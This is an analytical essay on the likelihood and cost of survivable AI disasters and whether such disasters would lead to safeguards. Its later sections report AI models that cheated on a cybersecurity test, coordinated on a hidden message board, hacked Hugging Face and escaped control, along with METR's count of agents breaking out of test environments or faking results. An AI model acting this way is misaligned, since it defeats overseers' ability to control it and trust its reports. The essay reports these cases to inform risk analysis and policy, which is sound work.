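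In a 2023 follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, includes an outcome that combines extinction with declines in population and very low reported well-being. A forecast for that combination helps in judging how badly AI might turn out, but it doesn't show how much of the probability belongs to disasters that people would survive.

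The estimates people quote most often in 2026 also don't clearly separate existential catastrophes from disasters that humanity would survive. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September, collects estimates of "p(doom)", the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, between 10% and 25%. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Amodei's range is for a "catastrophic outcome", which could include a disaster that humanity survived.

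Geoffrey Hinton is unusual in having recently made both kinds of forecast. He puts p(doom) at 10% to 20%, but in November he more or less expected a survivable disaster, an AI "Chernobyl", by the end of 2027. The probabilities differ greatly, but the forecasts cover different periods, and the "Chernobyl" could be an attack that people had ordered. He also told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

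### Disasters on the scale of Bhopal

Few surveys cover disasters as small as Bhopal. The tournament's threshold for catastrophe is about 160,000 times the 5,000 deaths that the regional blackout would cause. A forecaster could be certain that AI would cause ten such blackouts by 2050 and still give a very low probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith's $1 trillion threshold is lower, but still about 700 times the cost at which Bounded loss of control begins.

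Published scenarios can't show how likely an intermediate disaster is, because writers choose them to illustrate an argument. Extrapolating from small incidents is also unreliable. Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the chance that an AI system would kill eight billion people by fitting statistical distributions to records of serious AI incidents, and described the fit as tenuous and poor. A shorter extrapolation, from today's incidents to thousands of deaths, would be less speculative, but the 2026 incidents include no deaths to extrapolate from.

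Small earthquakes, wars and industrial accidents are all much more common than large ones. AI malfunctions will probably follow the same pattern, since nothing about them makes extreme outcomes especially likely. Deliberate takeover attempts are the most likely exception. Unless one agrees with Yampolskiy that an existential catastrophe is almost certain, it is therefore reasonable to think that a Bhopal-scale AI disaster is considerably more likely than an existential one, though how much more likely is unknown.

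Forecasters could reduce the uncertainty with fairly little effort. They could estimate the chance that an AI system acting against its operators' instructions will kill at least 1,000 people in a single event before 2030, and make a separate estimate for pure malfunctions. These forecasts would resolve soon enough to show whose judgment deserved more trust, unlike a forecast of extinction by 2100.

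## The case for preventing disasters that humanity would survive

An AI disaster on the scale of Bhopal is probably much likelier than an existential catastrophe, but that alone doesn't make it the better target for prevention. Many philosophers who write about existential risk think that losing humanity's whole future would be so much worse that preventing it should come first. The case for preventing survivable disasters for their own sake has four premises:

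1. Such disasters are likely enough to matter.
2. Their harm is very great by ordinary standards.
3. Some measures reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.
4. People should prevent a great and reasonably likely harm when they can do so at an acceptable cost.

If all four premises are true, these disasters are worth preventing whatever one believes about extinction. None of the premises involves future generations, so people can accept them whether they expect AI to cause extinction or think it never could.

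### A $171 billion blackout

Suppose the regional blackout kills 5,000 people and does $100 billion of damage, counting burnt-out equipment, spoiled goods, repairs and undelivered electricity. American agencies put a dollar value on preventing deaths using the *value of a statistical life*, which they estimate from what people pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying, or the extra wages they accept for a slightly higher risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

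The 5,000 deaths, at $14.2 million each, come to $71 billion, which brings the disaster's total cost to $171 billion. If the disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and safeguards would halve that chance, they are worth 0.5% of $171 billion, or $855 million a year.

The 1% is an assumption, but the first premise doesn't depend on an exact probability. Safeguards that cost $100 million a year and halve the risk pay for themselves if the yearly chance is above about 0.12%, so people who disagree about whether the chance is 0.5% or 5% can still agree to buy them.

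The second premise is weaker for disasters at the lower end of the range. The blackout would kill as many people as six weeks of traffic on American roads, where about 41,000 people die each year. At a 1% yearly chance, it would kill 50 people a year on average. This is a fair reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on preventing such disasters rather than hundreds of billions. But the range extends to a pandemic that kills a billion people, which is very great harm by any standard. The dollar value placed on each death may also be too low. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* suggests valuing deaths in nuclear winters and engineered pandemics above deaths on the road, because they are more unpleasant. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have recommended the same for deaths from cancer.

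The third premise is the hardest to support for AI. Nobody has measured how much any safeguard lowers the chance of an AI disaster, so the assumption that safeguards would halve it is a guess. If they cut the risk by only a twentieth, they are worth $85.5 million a year, less than the $100 million they cost. The cost should also include whatever people lose by using AI less. If the grid agents would save customers $2 billion a year, banning them to avoid this one disaster would cost more than it was worth. Measures that limit harm whatever its cause are easier to justify. Backup power in hospitals, for example, also saves lives when a storm cuts the electricity.

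Few people would reject the fourth premise outright. The serious objection is that the same money and effort could prevent something far worse.

### Parfit's two wars and Bostrom's rule

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. With today's population, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people and the second only 80 million more. Yet Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

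The reason is that most of history may still be to come. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If a billion years of civilisation were compressed into one day, the first 5,000 years would take less than half a second. People who survived the first war could still have the rest of that future, which the second war would make impossible.

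Parfit expected two very different groups to agree that extinction would be uniquely bad. Classical utilitarians would object to the loss of all the happiness that future people could have had. Others think the mere sum of happiness has little value, but care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, and the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in the future. There are other reasons to think extinction uniquely bad, such as the end of every family and culture.

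Public opinion on whether extinction is uniquely bad compared with near-extinction depends heavily on how researchers ask. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which only 23% of people judged that it was. The share rose to 50% when researchers asked people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than it is today.

Bostrom turned a similar view into a rule called *maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If the rule is applied strictly, a future with fifty blackouts caused by AI counts as no worse than a future with none, as long as the blackouts don't change the chance of existential catastrophe.

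This makes survivable disasters a lower priority, but not unimportant. Parfit says the 99% war would be worse than peace, and the smaller of the two losses he compares is still the death of nearly eight billion people. Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impartial concern for the world, but most decisions about AI safeguards aren't made on that basis. A utility that lets AI agents run its grid has a particular duty not to kill its own customers, and donating to research on extinction would not fulfill that duty.

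The objection also assumes that money not spent on preventing the blackout would go to preventing extinction, but most public money goes to neither. A safeguard that costs $100 million and is worth $855 million is a better use of public money than much ordinary spending, even if research on extinction would be better still.

Parfit's reasoning even strengthens the case for preventing the largest survivable disasters, because the survivors might not recover. A two-week blackout carries almost no such risk, but if there were a 1% chance that the 80 million survivors of the first war would never rebuild, that chance would be among the worst things about the war.

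### What cost-benefit analysis already justifies

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They consider disasters that kill at least five billion people, whether from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI. They use Ord's estimates to calculate at least a 17% chance of such a disaster in the next hundred years. If the risk is constant, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

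They propose a package of measures, including early detection of new pathogens, steps to avoid accidental nuclear war, and research on AI safety, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They calculate its benefits for the United States as follows:

- The package cuts the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points.
- Each catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 points.
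- Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

The package therefore passes the cost-benefit test, even though Shulman and Thornley chose a low value of life and a high discount rate. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. With the assumptions they find more reasonable, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

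The 0.1-point reduction in risk is the weakest figure. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This explains what the estimate means but adds little evidence for it. However, they allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and that part could be justified by a much smaller reduction. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the decade's risk by one in 65,000.

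This calculation supports preventing survivable disasters less directly than it might seem to. It covers only disasters that kill at least five billion people, which excludes almost all survivable ones, and the 10% that Shulman and Thornley use for AI is Ord's estimate of *existential* risk. Much of the benefit of reducing AI risk therefore comes from preventing extinction, though the calculation counts only the deaths of living people.

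Shulman and Thornley's figures for pandemics are more useful here. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year. Judging by history, such pandemics happen about once a century, a 1% chance each year, so measures costing that much would need to remove only a fifth of the risk to be worthwhile. The pandemic measures they propose cost less than that, and can be justified without forecasting an unprecedented event. AI disasters have no comparable historical record, but some of the same measures would help if an AI system released a pathogen.

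Shulman and Thornley also object that Parfit's kind of reasoning "overshoots" as a basis for government policy. It implies that governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in existential risk, because the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad. Governments might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would reject this, so no democratic government could keep it up. A government that followed ordinary cost-benefit analysis would rarely ask citizens to pay much more than the protection is worth to them.

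Shulman and Thornley expect cost-benefit analysis and a focus on existential risk to overlap a great deal in practice, since work on AI safety and engineered pandemics does well on both. The two approaches differ most on disasters that people would probably survive. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war over a century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at about 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war therefore ranks higher on cost-benefit analysis, as would preventing blackouts caused by AI. Refuges where a few survivors could restart civilisation rank lower, because they would save very few of the people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them out of moral concern. At $5 per American per year, that would be $1.65 billion a year.

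### Tiny probabilities and vast futures

A second group of critics questions whether the size of the possible future should matter so much. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare the case for putting extinction first to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the punishment for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it would outweigh every other concern. They think extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, but that flawed AI far short of superintelligence could cause "potentially even millions" of deaths, for example through an error in an automated nuclear weapon.

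The comparison works against anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, but Parfit's argument doesn't require that. A finite loss, however large, matters less as it becomes less likely. The probability also isn't clearly tiny. Even the sceptical superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that.

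The worry about tiny probabilities is stronger for a single action. AI might have a 1% chance of causing extinction, but a particular research grant might have only a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it. Some philosophers call it *fanaticism* to let such a small chance of an enormous gain decide what to do, and many people intuitively reject this. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which a hundred billion people live wonderful, free and peaceful lives. They say that, intuitively, people should not give up this future for a 0.1% chance of a better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, however good the better one would be.

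One could justify that intuition by claiming that the value of a future has an upper limit. But then the best thing to do today could depend on how many happy aliens already exist, because they might have brought the universe close to the limit. Rejecting fanaticism would also count against some work on survivable disasters, since a single safety test has only a small chance of preventing a particular blackout.

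The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, makes a different argument that doesn't depend on distrusting small probabilities. In Thorstad's simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then:

*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, or 0.5*v*, whether the risk per century is 20% or 2%. At 20%, the formula gives 4*v*. Surviving this century secures the century itself and a future worth another 4*v*, or 5*v* in total. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10% of 5*v*. At 2%, surviving secures 50*v*, but halving the risk raises the chance of survival by only one point, which is worth 1% of 50*v*.

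Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century of human life, because humanity would face the same danger in the next one. Reducing the risk by a trillionth of its level is worth a trillionth of that. With eight billion people, that is about ten months of one person's life, less than many charities could achieve.

High risk today makes prevention enormously valuable only if the danger will soon pass. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming that risk is 20% per century during a dangerous period and 0.01% per century afterward. The cut is worth 160 centuries of human life if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, three centuries of life if it lasts 20, and only a tenth of a century if it lasts 50. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth would make humanity safe quickly enough.

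Thorstad doesn't address the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every risk. This omission matters a lot when the risk comes from AI. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, also quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. If Beckstead is right, the future's expected value remains vast.

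Thorstad's model would narrow the gap between survivable and existential disasters. With a constant 20% risk of extinction per century, extinction this century would destroy five centuries' worth of value, and a disaster that destroyed a tenth of this century's value would be a fiftieth as bad. On Parfit's billion-year view, the fraction would be closer to one in a hundred million. But the model narrows the gap by lowering the value of preventing extinction, while the value of preventing a survivable disaster, such as a blackout, stays the same.

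### Disasters that leave lasting damage

MacAskill and Assadi accept that the long-term future matters enormously but reject maxipok. They argue that the rule makes sense only if almost every possible future is either nearly worthless or close to some very high value. They think many futures could fall in between. For example, groups with different values might divide the resources of space, and only some might use their share well.

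They compare actions by how much each one changes the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and how much it changes the value of the long-term future if humanity does avoid it. Their main example is a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero but make all of the future 5% worse through permanent authoritarian control. Without the government, the expected value of the future is 99% of what it could be, and with it, 95%. Following Maxipok would mean choosing the government, even though that lowers the expected value of the future.

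This argument gives extra weight to a survivable disaster only if the disaster has lasting effects. If a blackout ends and life returns to normal, its effect on the distant future may be close to zero. But a government might take emergency powers during the blackout and never give them up. MacAskill and Assadi describe how a dictator might hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then use advanced AI to make the regime permanent. They think that some set of values or institutions becoming practically permanent this century is at least as likely as extinction.

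A small chance that a disaster would permanently worsen the future could matter more than the immediate damage. To use invented numbers, a disaster with a 1% chance of making the whole future 5% worse would lower the future's expected value by 0.05%. That is as bad as a 0.05-percentage-point increase in the risk of extinction, if extinction leaves a future with no value. But a disaster could also lead to better institutions, so its lasting effects don't always strengthen the case for preventing it.

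In a discussion of the forum post *Against Maxipok*, one commenter objected that most lasting changes with predictable effects would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. The commenter argued that such changes would therefore count as existential catastrophes, which maxipok already covers. This may well be true of a permanent AI-backed dictatorship, but it is less convincing for smaller changes, such as a lasting shift in which countries control AI.

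### Duties to people alive now

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, think that ethics is "about more than doing the math". They want AI ethics to start by making sure that people living now can lead at least minimally good lives. They think talk of human annihilation makes other threats look trivial, although threats short of extinction are "hardly inconsequential". Richards and colleagues add that governments can pass only so many laws each year and researchers have limited attention, so making extinction a global priority would take resources from other problems.

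Neither article measures how much crowding out happens. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that talk of rogue superintelligence also draws policymakers' attention to AI safety in general. Jecker and colleagues are mainly concerned about bias, privacy and the power of technology companies, so their argument might also count against spending much to prevent a blackout that hasn't happened.

Duties to living people are a good reason not to sacrifice them for future generations. But extinction would also kill everyone alive now, so these duties don't show that preventing survivable disasters should take priority over preventing extinction.

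### Ranking the two risks

That difference is large even if we count only Americans alive today. At $14.2 million each, the deaths of all 340 million would be a loss of about $4,830 trillion, equal to about 28,000 of the $171 billion blackouts. This total is about 160 times the country's yearly output, so it is useful only for comparing losses. It is also about nine times Stix and colleagues' figure for the extinction of all humanity, which rests partly on a much lower value of life.

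The ranking also depends on how likely each event is and how much people can reduce the risk. The superforecasters' forecasts imply a yearly chance of about 0.005% for human extinction caused by AI, and about 0.02% for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity but not everyone. The table uses those rates and the assumed 1% for the blackout. The risk reductions are also assumptions.

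| Risk | Yearly chance | Assumed reduction | Loss to living Americans | Value of the reduction per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout that kills 5,000 people | 1% | A half | $171 billion | $855 million |
| Pandemic that kills a tenth of the population | 0.02% | A hundredth | $483 trillion | About $970 million |
| Extinction | 0.005% | A hundredth | $4,830 trillion | About $2.4 billion |
| Extinction | 0.005% | A thousandth | $4,830 trillion | About $240 million |

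Halving the risk of the blackout is worth as much as reducing the risk of extinction by about 0.35%. A 1% reduction in extinction risk would be worth almost three times as much, and a 0.1% reduction less than a third as much. Nobody knows whether a given research programme would reduce extinction risk by more or less than 0.35%, and people who confidently claim that one kind of disaster must come first are usually relying on an unstated guess about this. Counting future generations would raise the value of the extinction programmes about fivefold in Thorstad's simplest model with a 20% risk, and enormously on Parfit's view.

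The largest survivable disasters come much closer to extinction than the blackout does. By the superforecasters' estimates, if AI catastrophes with survivors killed more than about 22% of people on average, they would account for more expected deaths among living people than extinction would.

Even someone whose first priority is preventing extinction has reason to fund some protection against smaller disasters, because each additional measure against extinction tends to achieve less than the one before. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Whichever measure is adopted first removes half a percentage point of risk, but the second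 removes only a quarter of a point. Once the best measures against extinction are funded, the next one might reduce risk by only the amount in the table's last row, in which case the money would do more good protecting the grid.

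## Whether an intermediate disaster would bring effective safeguards

A *warning shot* is a harmful event short of existential catastrophe that could alert people to a greater danger. An AI warning shot might lead governments to prevent a worse disaster. Chemical and aviation disasters have led to effective safeguards, but those successes depended on conditions that an AI disaster might not meet.

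### Chemical plants and aircraft

In July 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud containing highly toxic dioxin. Nobody died at the time, but hundreds of people had to leave their homes and about 200, most of them children, developed a severe skin disease. In 1982 the European Communities adopted the Seveso Directive, which made operators of dangerous sites identify their hazards, write safety reports and prepare emergency plans. Governments tightened it after the Bhopal gas leak and again after a 1986 warehouse fire in Switzerland poisoned the Rhine. The current version covers about 12,000 sites.

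Bhopal also changed the law in the United States, where Union Carbide had its headquarters. In August 1985 a leak at one of the company's plants in West Virginia sent more than 100 people to hospital. The following year Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires companies to tell local officials what hazardous chemicals they hold. In 1990 Congress ordered rules to prevent accidental releases and created the Chemical Safety Board, an independent body that investigates chemical accidents.

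Aviation has the best record of disasters leading to effective safeguards. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Two years later Congress put a single agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration, in charge of American airspace. Since 1967 the National Transportation Safety Board has investigated crashes and recommended changes. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight had fallen from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines and navigation explain part of this improvement, but investigators' findings influenced many of the changes in design and training.

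In these precedents, the rules came late and tended to cover the kind of accident that had already happened. The Seveso Directive came six years after the accident, and American companies had until 1999, more than 14 years after Bhopal, to comply with the main rule on preventing chemical releases. That rule's list of substances did not include ammonium nitrate, which exploded at a fertiliser store in West, Texas, in 2013 and killed 15 people.

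Even aviation regulators can fail to act adequately on a clear warning. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, the FAA calculated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the fault. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Regulators grounded the fleet only after a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, killing 157 people.

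### Eight conditions for a useful warning

A disaster is most likely to bring about strong safeguards if it meets eight conditions. It must be likely enough to happen, and it must come while people can still prevent something worse. It should be visceral, sudden and unexpected, so that people notice it and change their minds. They must attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development in response. Somebody must also have a workable response ready.

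The table applies the conditions to three cases. People could cause the pandemic or the attack on infrastructure by misusing AI, in which case it would not be a loss of control.

| Condition | AI-linked pandemic | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure | Autonomous AI that escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Uncertain | Fairly likely | Has already happened on a small scale |
| Timely | Doubtful | Probably | Yes if the AI is weak, doubtful if it is strong |
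| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if daily life stops | Only if it does visible harm |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful if attacks worsen gradually | Doubtful if escapes worsen gradually |
| Unexpected | Yes | Doubtful after years of warnings | Less so after 2026 |
| Attributed to AI | Doubtful | Probably | Yes, if good records survive |
| Backlash | Doubtful | Doubtful | Possible |
| Response ready | Mostly for pandemics, not AI | Mostly for infrastructure, not AI | Draft laws on audits and reporting |

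An AI-linked pandemic could kill millions of people without anyone proving that AI had a part in it. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million excess deaths, and scientists still disagree about its origin. Showing that AI had helped design a pathogen would be even harder. The AI company might have deleted the relevant conversations, or the culprits might have split their questions among several accounts or run an open model on their own computers. Governments would also want to use AI to develop vaccines, so the disaster could easily increase support for the technology. And a severe pandemic could occupy governments for years while AI development continued.

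An attack on infrastructure would be easier to trace. The strength of the public reaction would probably depend more on the disruption to daily life than on the attackers' skill. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours. The attack was technically impressive, but few people elsewhere remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down and drivers queued for petrol. Within three weeks the US government had issued its first mandatory cybersecurity rules for pipelines.

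Those rules applied to pipelines, though, and did not address the tools hackers use. An AI-assisted attack might likewise lead to better-protected power stations and more spending on AI for cyber defence, but no new limits on AI itself.

An autonomous AI that escaped control would be the clearest evidence that AI was dangerous in its own right, because there would be no terrorist or hostile state to blame. But the escape itself would just be software running on computers where it shouldn't be, and most people wouldn't notice it unless the AI then did something like black out a region for two weeks. People would have time to respond if the AI was weak, but one strong enough to stay free for months might already be too strong to remove.

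If each of the eight conditions had an 80% chance of being met and they were independent, a disaster would have only a 17% chance of meeting them all. That estimate is too low because several of the conditions tend to occur together. For example, a sudden disaster is usually visceral as well. A disaster can also lead to better safeguards without meeting all eight. After the Grand Canyon collision, flying became much safer even though hardly anyone turned against it. Halting AI development would require a backlash, but improving safeguards for the systems people already use depends on one much less.

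### COVID-19 and the wrong lesson

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a warning shot would help much. They expect any survivable AI disaster to come from a fairly weak system, so they think people might draw conclusions from it that don't apply to superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies could say that the real danger was bad people, and that the companies must hurry to build AI for pandemic defence. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies could say that a smarter AI would have seen through the trick.

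Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is COVID-19. Before the pandemic, some experts had warned about lax laboratory safety and about *gain-of-function* research, which can make viruses deadlier or more contagious. Nobody has ruled out a laboratory leak as the cause of the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a small chance that such research had just killed millions of people should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. They add that a ban would have done little harm, because few researchers do this work and its benefits have been negligible. Yet as of August 2025 the research continued largely unrestricted around the world, and they think the issue may now be harder to address because it has become so political.

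COVID-19 is strong evidence that a large disaster doesn't guarantee a sensible response, but it is weaker evidence about disasters with a known cause. Investigators could trace the dioxin at Seveso and the gas at Bhopal to a particular plant, whereas people who opposed limits on virus research could say that COVID-19 had come from an animal market. A much smaller warning had worked better a few years earlier. In 2014, after American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, the White House paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and two other viruses, though the pause ended in 2017. The accidents had killed nobody, but their cause was clear.

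President Trump eventually ordered a halt to US federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, more than five years after the COVID-19 pandemic began. The halt was to last until officials had written a new policy, and it did not bind other countries.

A blackout caused by AI agents would probably be more like Bhopal than COVID-19, because the utility would know which agents had opened the breakers. But the regulatory successes don't fully answer Yudkowsky and Soares. The chemical laws made similar accidents less likely. A law passed after the blackout might likewise make AI accidents on power grids less likely, without reducing the chance that a far more capable system takes control permanently.

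The cause of an intermediate disaster would affect how much its remedies also protect against existential catastrophe. If a corrupted sensor had misled AI agents, the obvious remedies would be better sensors and manual backups, which would do nothing to stop a misaligned superintelligence. If the agents had hidden their aims during testing, the remedies would include better tests for deception, which matter for more capable systems too. A disaster caused by misalignment would therefore probably be a more useful warning than an equally deadly malfunction.

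Preparation also affects what people conclude from a shock. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Some officials already wanted to do that and used the attacks as an opportunity. Politicians who were already worried about superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in a similar way. The example suggests that a prepared group can achieve a lot after a disaster, whether or not its plan is good.

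The Institute for Security and Technology designed its warning levels partly to help policymakers identify when to pause and make a "calibrated intervention", according to Ritika Verma, one of the designers. A government that had agreed in advance what each level would trigger would have less to argue about during a crisis.

### Real failures for engineers to study

Accidents might help mainly by giving engineers real failures to study. On this view, most people already want AI to be safe, as they do aircraft, but researchers lack detailed knowledge of how systems fail outside the laboratory. A small accident could be enough, because it could provide this evidence without frightening the public.

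Spaceflight offers some evidence that a disaster can bring effective safeguards. *What will be AI's Challenger disaster* (2025) recounts that after the *Challenger* explosion, a presidential commission investigated and NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two years while it changed its technology and safety culture. But the improvement didn't last. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on re-entry, and investigators found that NASA had again come to treat a known fault as acceptable.

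Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers can learn from accidents when they already understand the machine. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when an AI misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

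OpenAI's investigation of the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face is a good test of this disagreement. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) identifies several causes in some detail. The models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and cheating had earned rewards and become more common in a training run that contributed to the main model. The models also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board were among those 198.

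These findings are specific enough for a company to act on by removing impossible tasks, giving models an acceptable way to give up, and no longer rewarding cheating. But the findings describe the conditions in which the behaviour arose, not the mechanism inside the model, and OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed". They explain more than Yudkowsky and Soares would lead one to expect, but much less than NASA's findings after Apollo 1.

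The outside investigation was also far weaker than one by an independent accident board. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says that three researchers from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had six days to examine more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million message board entries. The researchers relied heavily on one of OpenAI's models, which had taken part in the incident. They could not use the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents, and OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although the activity had begun in May.

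METR has since asked AI companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR has already documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

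Small failures can also add to the complacency that Leveson found in industry. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes how, when nothing terrible follows a warning, people with reasons to ignore it conclude that they safely can. One OpenAI team had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. Another rebuilt a service after an outage in early July without realising what the agents had been doing. An OpenAI employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while" (Booth 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

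### Why fear might not slow a race

Even if a disaster convinced everyone that AI was dangerous, competition might keep them racing. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries or companies that are close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that people can. Whichever deploys it first is the leader, and the other is the follower. The model has five main quantities:

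- *V* is the value of AGI if it works as intended.
- *I* is the leader's cost of deploying it.
- *π* is the probability that it is aligned, which rises with time spent on safety research.
- *D* is the loss that each side suffers if it is misaligned.
- *S* is the share of the value that goes to the follower.

The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

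The disaster term, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so a player choosing between leading and following can ignore it, however large *D* is. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

Suppose that AGI is worth $3 trillion, deploying it costs $1 trillion, the AGI has an 80% chance of being aligned, and the leader gets all of its value. If misalignment would cost each side $20 trillion, the leader expects to lose $2.6 trillion and the follower $4 trillion. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but leading is still $1.4 trillion better than following. Now suppose that a warning shot convinces both sides that misalignment would cost them $50 trillion each. The leader then expects to lose $8.6 trillion and the follower $10 trillion, so leading is still $1.4 trillion better.

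Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy AGI despite an expected loss. A higher *D* widens this region because AGI must then be worth more to justify deployment on its own merits, while the incentive to be first stays the same.

A warning shot could speed up the race if each side thought its own AI was safer than its rival's. In the same example, suppose each side gives its rival's AI only a 78% chance of being aligned. The advantage of leading then rises from $1.8 trillion to $2.4 trillion as the cost of misalignment rises from $20 trillion to $50 trillion, because a player that fears disaster more has more reason to keep the technology from a rival it considers less careful.

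Liability changes the result if only the leader pays it. In the example, a penalty of more than $7 trillion for deploying a misaligned AI would make following better than leading, because a 20% chance of paying $7 trillion cancels the $1.4 trillion advantage. Tan calculates that if the leader takes the whole prize, a penalty of 2*D* would make the leader wait until deployment benefited the two sides combined, since each would suffer *D*. Nobody could collect the penalty after an existential catastrophe, so Tan proposes that developers put up the money beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification.

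Tan accepts that nobody could cover a penalty of twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller one would still make early deployment less attractive, and penalties for disasters that people survive would be easier to cover. Sharing AGI's value would also help. In the example, guaranteeing the follower 30% of that value would make waiting slightly better than leading. An intermediate disaster could therefore slow the race if it led governments to introduce liability or a way to share AGI's value, but Tan thinks it would have little effect otherwise.

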